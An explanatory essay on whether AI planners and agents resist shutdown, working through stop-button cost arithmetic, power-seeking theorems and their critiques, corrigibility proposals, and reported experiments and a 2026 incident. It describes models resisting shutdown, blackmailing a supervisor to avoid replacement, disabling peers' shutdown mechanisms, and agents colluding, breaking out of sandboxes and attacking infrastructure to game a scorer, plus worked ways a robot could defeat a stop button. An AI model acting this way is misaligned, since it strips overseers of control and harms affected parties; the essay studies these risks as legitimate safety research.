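Suppose the direct aisle is closed and the warehouse robot has to take the 6-minute route to the packing desk. A supervisor carries a remote stop button, and the world model puts the chance that she will press it during the trip at 0.1. The cost is one unit for each minute until the parcel arrives, or 60 if it never does. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected cost is

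0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4.

The robot could instead spend a minute disabling the button's receiver before it sets off, for a total of 7. Or it could take an 8-minute route through a part of the building that the button's signal doesn't reach. The planner picks the plan with the lowest cost, so it disables the receiver. The cost includes only minutes and parcels, with no term for survival, but the button still affects the search because a stopped robot delivers nothing.

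When the designers find out, they add a penalty of 5 for disabling the button. That plan now costs 12, so the robot takes the route out of range, which costs 8 and also stops the button from working. A better guardrail would add 5 to any plan that stops the button from working, however it does so.

| Plan | No guardrail | Penalty for disabling | Penalty whenever the button cannot work | Same penalty, chance of a stop 0.2 |
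|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Disable the button | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Leave the button's range | 8 | 8 | 13 | 13 |

The better guardrail works while the chance of a stop is 0.1. If the supervisor gets worried and the chance rises to 0.2, the robot disables the button again. So a penalty of this size fails when people are most likely to need the button. A hard limit would exclude both plans at any probability, as long as the world model correctly predicts when the button cannot work. But it would allow the robot to wait for the supervisor's lunch break, because the button still works when nobody is there to press it.

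Write c for the cost of finishing undisturbed, N for the cost of a stop, p for the chance of a stop and d for the extra cost of preventing one. Prevention is cheaper when

p × (N − c) > d.

Here the left side is 0.1 × 54 = 5.4, and disabling the button adds only 1 to the cost. The planner would disable it for any chance of a stop above about 2%. In the coffee problem that Russell put to LeCun in 2019, preventing a stop added no cost, so any chance of one was enough. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive ends when the coffee arrives. This also fits the formula, because a stop after the delivery adds no cost. His answer is less reassuring for a robot with standing orders to keep the shelves full, because that task has no end.

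### From one robot to most goals

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that cases like the robot's are typical. Whatever its final goal, a system is usually more likely to achieve it if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal, improves its abilities and gets more resources. Bostrom inferred that a wide variety of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, a claim called instrumental convergence.

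*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this informal argument into a theorem. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number that the agent tries to maximize, so a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total of rewards.

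They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of { V*(s, γ) − R(s) }

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 per step on average, so that state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. Power in this sense depends on the agent's options, and a robot that is permanently off has no options.

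The main result is that agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any one particular state that they would never leave, provided that they have other places to settle. Shutdown is usually such a state. "Tend" means that the result holds for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose a robot can end up off, at its charging dock or at the packing desk, and the rewards for the three are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being off gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and the optimal robot avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown and no ties, shutdown would be best in only 1 arrangement in 100.

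The theorem is about the share of these rearrangements that favour shutdown. It does not give the probability that a real system will resist, because designers do not assign rewards at random. If they give the 10 to being off, the robot switches itself off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say this may be hard. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Seeking power is not always the best policy in their model. In one small environment, one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but has a probability of only 1/3 of being the better move.

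The theorem is weaker than the near-universal tendency to self-preservation that Bengio and colleagues describe, because it holds only for most rearrangements of the rewards in certain kinds of environment. For a particular written cost, the designers can calculate directly whether avoiding shutdown lowers it, as in the robot's case, without counting rearrangements.

### Planners that accept new targets

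Real planners are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a looser condition, retargetability. Suppose a decision-maker has adjustable settings, such as a reward for each outcome, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if rearranging its settings can turn any choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this without producing the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

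If A is death and B is two kinds of fruit for an agent playing Pac-Man, the reward for death can be swapped with the reward for either fruit, so n is 2. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that dies whatever its settings are, because that agent is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms are more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms and few rewards. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on where it goes. A newer one, Go-Explore, can find distant rooms, so changing the rewards can send it there. Turner and Tadepalli expect powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable in the same way.

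LeCun counts much the same flexibility as an advantage of planners. A planner that can switch among many jobs is more useful, and for many of those jobs it has to stay on. The theorem still leaves open which cost designers will pick. Turner and Tadepalli say their result gives no cause for concern if an AI is aligned with human interests or if its decisions are not retargetable. They add that retargetability over immediate actions, rather than final outcomes, seems less worrying but also less useful.

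*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, gives a related result about goals that a system learns. It considers a new situation in which the system can shut down or go to states it never visited in training. For any reward function under which shutting down is best, exchanging the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the system can keep revisiting gives a second reward function under which shutting down is no longer best, at least if the future counts for enough. Both reward functions fit the training equally well.

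How worrying this is depends on whether training is equally likely to produce either one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers equal likelihood implausible because today's systems generalize from what they have learned. He says that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. In LeCun's design, the question arises mainly for the critic, not for terms that designers wrote by hand.

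### Objections to instrumental convergence

LeCun's main objection is that subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives. The robot example shows that a subgoal can arise without any such drive, but it also supports his point about strength. Leaving the button alone can never cost more than 60, the cost of certain failure. A penalty of more than 53 on every plan that defeats the button would therefore protect it, however likely a stop became. This works if the designers know the highest cost of failure and the world model identifies every way of defeating the button. If they later raise the cost of a lost parcel to 600 without raising the penalty, the penalty may no longer protect the button.

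In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take time and might fail. In the robot's formula, d stands for the time such an attempt adds. If disabling the button and driving out of its range each added 6 minutes to the trip, the robot would do neither.

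Gallow then tests the thesis on a superintelligent agent whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. He asks whether rationality alone makes some of its choices more likely than chance, meaning more than 1 in n when it has n options. He finds three biases:

- towards choices that leave less to chance
- towards keeping its present desires
- towards choices that allow more choices later

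Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. For example, gathering resources first would delay an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Gallow's result is narrower than it may look. Disabling a stop button leaves less to chance and often keeps more choices open, so two of his biases may favour it in a particular case. Gallow accepts this for the second bias. His agent has random desires, while a delivery robot has a job that it can finish only if it stays on. He notes that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside. For a robot with a known job, the answer under his analysis depends on the cost it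 minimizes and the decision it faces.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks capable AI could be similar. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence about language models, which learn a lot about what people object to. A planner would need both that knowledge and a cost term that refers to those objections.

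Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues' theorem counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then get rid of a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might answer that a clever agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and the fact that shutdown is only one state gives little reason to expect an agent to avoid it.

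The Dreamland argument is a good reason not to treat the theorem's proportions as probabilities. But it doesn't change the robot's cost calculation, because the parcel stays undelivered whether the robot is switched off or asleep.

Other philosophers question what convergence arguments assume about rational agents. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Both objections have less force against a cost-minimizing planner. For such a planner, promoting a goal means lowering the predicted cost. The planner also scores future states with its current cost function, so a plan that lets people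 replace that function may score badly, even if rationality does not require the planner to preserve its goals.

### When the planner leaves the button alone

The incentive disappears if the world model does not represent shutdown. The planner then predicts that it will deliver the parcel whatever it does, so the three plans cost 6, 7 and 8, and it leaves the button alone. But shutdown is hard to keep out of the world model in LeCun's design, because the model learns from observation and corrects itself when a prediction fails, as it would if the robot stopped halfway through a trip. Designers could keep such cases out of the training data, but the robot could not then plan for a safe stop, for example by keeping a heavy load off a ramp where halting would be dangerous.

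A short horizon can have the same effect. Suppose the penalty for a lost parcel comes at the end of the shift and the planner looks only 3 minutes ahead. At the start of the trip, every plan costs 3, so disabling the button has no advantage. When the robot is 2 minutes from the desk, a stop would add only 1 to the cost within its horizon. With a 0.1 chance of a stop, leaving the button alone has an expected cost of 2.1, and disabling it costs 3.

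A short horizon also makes the robot plan poorly, because it can't compare whole routes. LeCun's remedy is the critic, which can restore the incentive to avoid being switched off. Once the critic has learned from enough stored cases that a stopped robot ends the shift with a charge of 60, it will add that charge to its forecast for any predicted state in which the robot has stopped. The planner then has a reason to disable the button, even though its simulation ends after 3 minutes.

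The designers can also change the cost so that being stopped counts the same as finishing the task, an approach known as indifference. If the supervisor presses the button, the robot's cost is 6, as it would have been for the delivery. The plans again cost 6, 7 and 8, this time with a world model that fully represents the button.

The cost assigned to a stop doesn't have to be exactly 6. With a 0.1 chance of a stop, any cost from 6 up to 16 keeps the robot from disabling the button, because disabling it takes a minute. The upper limit falls as a stop becomes more likely, reaching 8 at a chance of 0.5. A cost that is too low gives the robot a reason to stop itself. If the cost is 0 and the robot can reach the button, the lowest-cost plan is to press it at once.

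Indifference also means the robot does nothing to avoid accidental stops. Suppose people keep bumping into a stop button on the wall along the 6-minute route, so that half the trips end early, while a 7-minute route avoids the problem. The robot still takes the 6-minute route every time, so half its parcels never arrive.

Nate Soares and colleagues set a wider standard in 2015, which Thorstad lists. A system that people can correct should:

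- tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes

Indifference meets the first condition in the robot's case and removes one motive for deception, but it gives the robot no reason to repair the button. If the button's receiver breaks and fixing it takes a minute, the repair raises the cost from 6 to 7, so the robot leaves it broken. The last condition fails for a similar reason. If the robot sets up a second robot to help and fitting a stop button takes extra time, it leaves the button out to minimize cost. Designers could add penalties for a broken or missing button, but they would again have to write a term for each omission.

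### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the system a positive reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues model a robot that has a plan and can bypass human oversight and carry it out, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much the plan is worth to them.

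Here U is that value, and being off counts as 0. Carrying out the plan is worth the average of U. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person stops the plan whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worth less than carrying out the plan.

Suppose the robot plans to stack parcels near a door. There is a 0.8 chance that this is worth 10 units to the staff, and a 0.2 chance that the door is a fire exit, in which case it does 20 units of harm.

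- Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot waits because the staff know something it doesn't. If it were certain about the door, waiting would gain it nothing.

People also make mistakes. If the staff choose wrongly with probability e, whichever kind of door it is, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot does better to bypass them once e exceeds 1/3. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident in the plan. If it puts the chance that the plan is good at 0.99, bypassing the staff is better even at an error rate of 2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

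LeCun's planner treats its cost as the exact measure of success, so it has nothing to learn from a person who wants to stop it. LeCun values a fixed cost, but to make the off-switch game apply, designers would have to replace part of it with probabilities about what people want, and let the robot update them when somebody tries to switch it off. The robot would then need a good model of human preferences, and it would defer less as it became more confident in that model, whether or not the confidence was justified.

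### Thornley's proposal

Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown starts from a theorem that resembles the robot's sum. As Thorstad explains it, an agent can prevent somebody from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or try to press it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, most of them standard, such as that an agent which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

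One of the assumptions is that the agent's preferences depend only on what happens next, not on whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad questions whether this holds once a person has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when he tells it to. A request to shut down is also a warning that something may be badly wrong, as in the off-switch game. But a planner would respect requests only if its cost included a term for doing so or if its uncertainty about what people want led it to.

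Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between trajectories, or whole courses of events, of the same length. A trajectory that the supervisor cuts short differs in length from a completed one, so the agent has no preference between them and no reason to spend a minute changing the odds of being switched off. It still prefers fast deliveries to slow ones among trajectories of the same length.

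Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They score an agent on two measures, where P(l) is the probability that its game has length l:

Neutrality = − the sum over l of { P(l) × log₂ P(l) }

Usefulness = the sum over l of { P(l) × (coins collected at length l ÷ the most possible at length l) }

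Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score well on both measures and still perform badly. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin gets perfect scores but averages 50.5 coins. An agent that always chose the long game would get 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. In a warehouse, an agent like this would have no preference for recharging its battery to keep working, even when its owners wanted it to.

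### What depends on the design

Planning alone implies only that the system chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. A stop button can affect that choice only if the world model represents the stop and the forecast extends far enough to include its consequences. Even then, the system will prevent the stop only if doing so adds less to the predicted cost than it saves.

LeCun's current planners, such as LeWorldModel, probably fail to meet even the first of these conditions, so their success isn't evidence for or against shutdown avoidance. Shutdown tests for today's AI agents, such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), don't settle the question either, because those agents have no separate written cost function to examine.

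The more capable agent that LeCun wants to build would probably foresee a shutdown and how much it would raise the agent's cost, which leaves the design of the cost function as the main protection. For a warehouse robot, designers can keep the penalty for failure low, assign jobs that end, and set a hard limit on tampering. An agent that manages a company's affairs for a year has much more to lose from a shutdown, and it can influence the people who would order one. Its designers would need a cost function that scores a shutdown correctly in situations they have not thought of.

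## What tests and incidents show about today's agents

To learn how today's AI agents respond to a stop button, researchers put them in situations where a shutdown would interrupt a task and count how often each response occurs. They rely on tests because nobody can calculate the agents' responses from a written cost function.

### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research ran the best-known of these experiments. They first reported it in 2025 and published a fuller version in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned them that using the command again would start a script that switched them off. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

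The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, because the models had a task and nothing indicated that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds the effects of rewording more surprising. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message said to comply even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

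Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different figure, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The difference may arise because Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. If so, whether an instruction works can depend on where it is placed.

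Thorstad warns against reading too much into the study. It used a single task, in which disobedience did no real harm, and most of the resistance that remained after rewording came from one of the thirteen models.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company's interpretability team also read the model's written reasoning. The team measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did. The model had to request the next problem immediately, and even a brief look around first counted as a failure. Each row below comes from 1,000 trials.

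| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes priority, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the user says a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

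In the second row, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the maths or at least saving the answers it had. In 89% of those failures, it also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 trials. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried them.

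The fourth row is good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions. The last row fits LeCun's reply to Russell about the coffee robot, since a model that has handed in its work has no task left to protect. But the first row fits Russell's side, because nobody asked Gemini to avoid a shutdown while it was working.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would interfere with the task, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The reader also doubted that developers could list every harmful subgoal in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task is different from seeking to survive whatever the task is, and that the experiment is no longer much evidence of survival-seeking.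 This distinction matters for judging today's models, but it matters less for LeCun's planner, which could disable a stop button to deliver one parcel without any general drive to survive.

The blackmail in a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic is harder to explain by an unfinished task. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers then tried a version in which the models had no assigned goal and the emails described a replacement with the same goals. Most of the models they tested still used blackmail.

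A planner that only minimized its cost function would have no reason to do this, because its successor would do the same job. The models may have been imitating human writing, in which characters about to be replaced often fight back. Distrust could also explain the behavior, since some models' reasoning questioned whether the replacement really had the same goals. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

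### Models that protect other models

In March 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported very high rates of peer preservation, Bengio's main evidence for imitation. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions, according to Fortune (2026). Gemini 3 Pro behaved most extremely overall, showing all four kinds of behaviour the researchers tracked.

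A Google DeepMind team had found, more reassuringly, that models' scheming and sabotage to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. The team noted that businesses hardly ever write prompts that do. Dawn Song of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal either, so an overemphasized goal can't explain the 99.7%.

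That helps Bengio's case, at least a little, because people often stand by those who have treated them well. But the figure covers only one model and one kind of relationship. A model might have learned to look after its partners from training that rewarded teamwork, in which case the cause would be reinforcement learning.

### Does training by reward make it worse?

Yufei He and colleagues compared the effects of training methods in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), named after Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. They expected models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, to show more instrumental behaviour than models tuned on human ratings. In one early case, a model assigned to make money started to copy itself.

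The expectation follows from Bengio's argument, but commercial models are a poor way to test it. They differ in size, training data and what their developers taught them to refuse, and any of these could explain a gap between the two groups. The Palisade results have the same weakness, since the models that resisted shutdown most were also the most capable. A cleaner experiment would start from one text-trained model, train copies by each method until they were equally good at ordinary tasks, and then give them the same shutdown tests.

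### The Hugging Face incident

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. Within a week, about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. The fullest account of how they behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

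About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

The agents were told to exploit only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, that weakness could not be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some noticed that they could leave messages on shared infrastructure. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

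Within hours the agents had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept. They did not simply submit them, because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work too and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the answers alone would have earned full marks. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it.

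METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 mentioned helping their peers.

Most of them recognized that the attack was not part of the job. In METR's reading of the transcripts, many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack went beyond the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." These findings point against an earlier report in Fortune (2026), published in July, that the agents were just completing a task and may not even have considered their work cheating.

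One agent, however, refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. But no agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might produce information for the rest. Many of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One that still had a very large computing budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, after estimating that the risk to its score was too high.

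METR's percentages are rough. Its researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, and they caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They did not have time to check the agents' motives in detail. The investigation also did not cover how the agents acquired these tendencies in training, which is what Bengio's explanation depends on most.

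### Two readings

LeCun told Fortune on October 1 that the agents had followed their instructions and that the sandboxes had failed to contain them. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports*). If he is right, a secure sandbox should prevent the harm, and agents with clear, achievable tasks should mostly behave safely.

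Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Impossible tasks caused much of the cheating. The shutdown tests are partly consistent with this, since clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" fits the evidence much less well. OpenAI had asked the agents to use one method on one target, and many of them recorded that they were doing something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That conclusion doesn't obviously flatter OpenAI, though the company has some interest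 in how people apportion the blame.

Bengio's September post explains such behaviour by reward-seeking and imitation. If agents seek reward, we would expect them to work for the score even when that does not serve the task, and to cooperate when their goals overlap. The incident closely matches this expectation. The agents built a joint research programme around a scorer, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Whenever they explained why, their aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

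If the agents were imitating people, we would expect some behaviour that looks human even when it doesn't raise the score, such as loyalty to a group. The volunteers fit this less clearly, because an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by helping others, and one OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. Of the 100 classified agents, 21 mentioned their peers as a reason to join, while 97 mentioned the scorer. On this evidence, reward-seeking explains more of the attack than imitation does.

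The incident also only partly fits the theory of instrumental subgoals. Much as the theory predicts, the agents gathered access and credentials without being told to. But they showed little tendency to keep themselves running, and some knowingly ended their own runs early. A survival subgoal may not appear when a run has a fixed budget and ends once it is scored.

LeCun mostly explains how the agents got out, and Bengio explains why they kept trying, so both may be right. The events just before the attack bear on Bengio's explanation. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. It fixed the flaw it found, wiped the messages that earlier agents had left, and restarted the experiments on July 7. By the next day, new agents had found other ways to communicate. LeCun can reply that the repaired system still had flaws. But if every new batch of agents looks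 for flaws, a sandbox has to be close to perfect, which takes more than basic competence in cybersecurity.

OpenAI could test the two readings further by running the same models in a sandbox with no outside connections, where half of the tasks are solvable and half are impossible. If only the agents with impossible tasks tried to cheat, that would suggest the test design was more to blame. If many agents with solvable tasks also tried, that would support Bengio's reading.

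### The missing test on a planner

All of these agents are learned policies. Their limits were sentences in a prompt, which they weighed against passing the test, and in July they usually put passing the test first. LeCun can fairly say that he has been warning about this weakness. In his design, a hard limit could exclude any plan that reaches beyond the target computer, even if the task was impossible, provided that the world model recognized such plans. No agent in these studies had a hard limit of that kind, so the results are not evidence that such a limit would fail.

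These cases do support Bengio's more general claim that capable systems adopt subgoals nobody requested when working toward a goal. The evidence about scores applies best to LeCun's design, because a planner whose cost function was the scorer's output would also have a reason to attack the scorer.

Nobody appears to have published a shutdown test on a planner with a learned world model. Such a test would not need a very capable system, and the warehouse robot could serve in simulation:

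1. Train the world model on recordings in which people sometimes stop the robot. Check on new recordings that it predicts the consequences of a stop, because a planner that can't foresee one will leave the button alone for the wrong reason.
2. Give the planner only a task cost and a way to defeat the button that takes a known amount of time. With the numbers from the earlier stop-button example, it should start to tamper once the chance of a stop passes about 2%.
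3. Repeat this with a disconnected button, and with a stop that comes only after the delivery. A planner that follows its cost should leave both alone.
4. Add a guardrail against tampering, first as a penalty and then as a hard limit. Count the violations in familiar scenes and in scenes unlike the training data.
5. Train a policy to copy the planner's actions, and run it through the same scenes.

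If the planner tampered at the predicted point in the second step, that would confirm that an ordinary task cost can produce shutdown avoidance in a learned system without human text or reward training. The fourth step would test LeCun's side. A hard limit that held in unfamiliar scenes would be the first direct evidence for his claim about guardrails. If it held only in familiar scenes, the fault would lie in the world model. The fifth step matters because a policy trained this way might keep disabling buttons after it no longer had a reason to.

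The experimenters would need many trials. Three hundred without a violation would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 without a violation, and the result would apply only to the kinds of scene they had thought to include.

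## Does stronger optimization at inference time give worse results?

That shutdown test has not been done yet, but researchers have measured what happens when planners, and language models with a simple search added, search harder. A search gets stronger when it compares more candidates, refines them for more rounds or looks further ahead. If Bengio is right, stronger search makes a flawed objective more dangerous, but LeCun needs it for an agent that can plan a trip to Paris.

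### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, or ways in which a proxy can stop tracking the true objective. They often occur together, and in the warehouse they might look like this:

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise. Some of the planner's time forecasts are too short by chance, and the route with the shortest forecast is probably one of them.
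- Extremal: the search reaches extreme states where the usual relationship no longer holds. Driving faster shortened every trip in the training data, so the planner picks a speed at which the robot skids.
- Causal: an action changes the proxy without changing the goal. A delivery counts once the desk scanner reads the barcode, so the robot shows the scanner the parcel and drives off with it.
- Adversarial: somebody else games the proxy. Staff who want their parcels first mark all of them as urgent.

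Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so any search over forecasts can produce them, even if the objective includes everything the designers care about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it gets stronger.

### Lucky errors

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner ranks plans only by a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error with the same distribution. If it picks the plan with the highest proxy score out of 100, that score averages about 3.55, but the plan's true value averages only about 1.77.

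The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51. The proxy has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and its best score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. For bell curves with a mean of 0, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true part of any score u:

average V, given U = u, is u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

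In this example, the winning plan's true value is on average half its score. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the winner would on average score 7.93 and have a true value of 0.79. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls this bias by its established name, the optimizer's curse. The bias makes the planner overconfident, but more search still helps because the winner's average true value keeps rising with the number of plans.

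A designer who knows the two variances can correct the scores by halving them. This fixes the forecast without changing the choice, because the ranking stays the same. The correction affects the choice only when some forecasts are noisier than others, as they would be for routes the robot has rarely driven.

Errors of another shape can remove the gain altogether. Under a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a search hardly ever finds one. Heavy-tailed errors are mostly small too, but huge ones turn up far more often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

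average V, given that V + X is at least t, approaches the average V of all plans as t grows.

An enormous score then nearly always comes from one enormous error, which is unrelated to the plan's true value. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the same average grows without limit instead.

The table compares the bell-curve error with an invented heavy-tailed one. In the heavy-tailed case, 999 plans in 1,000 have exact scores, and a fault in the world model adds more than 10 to the score of the other one. The amount added varies so widely that the plan with the largest error almost always gets the highest score.

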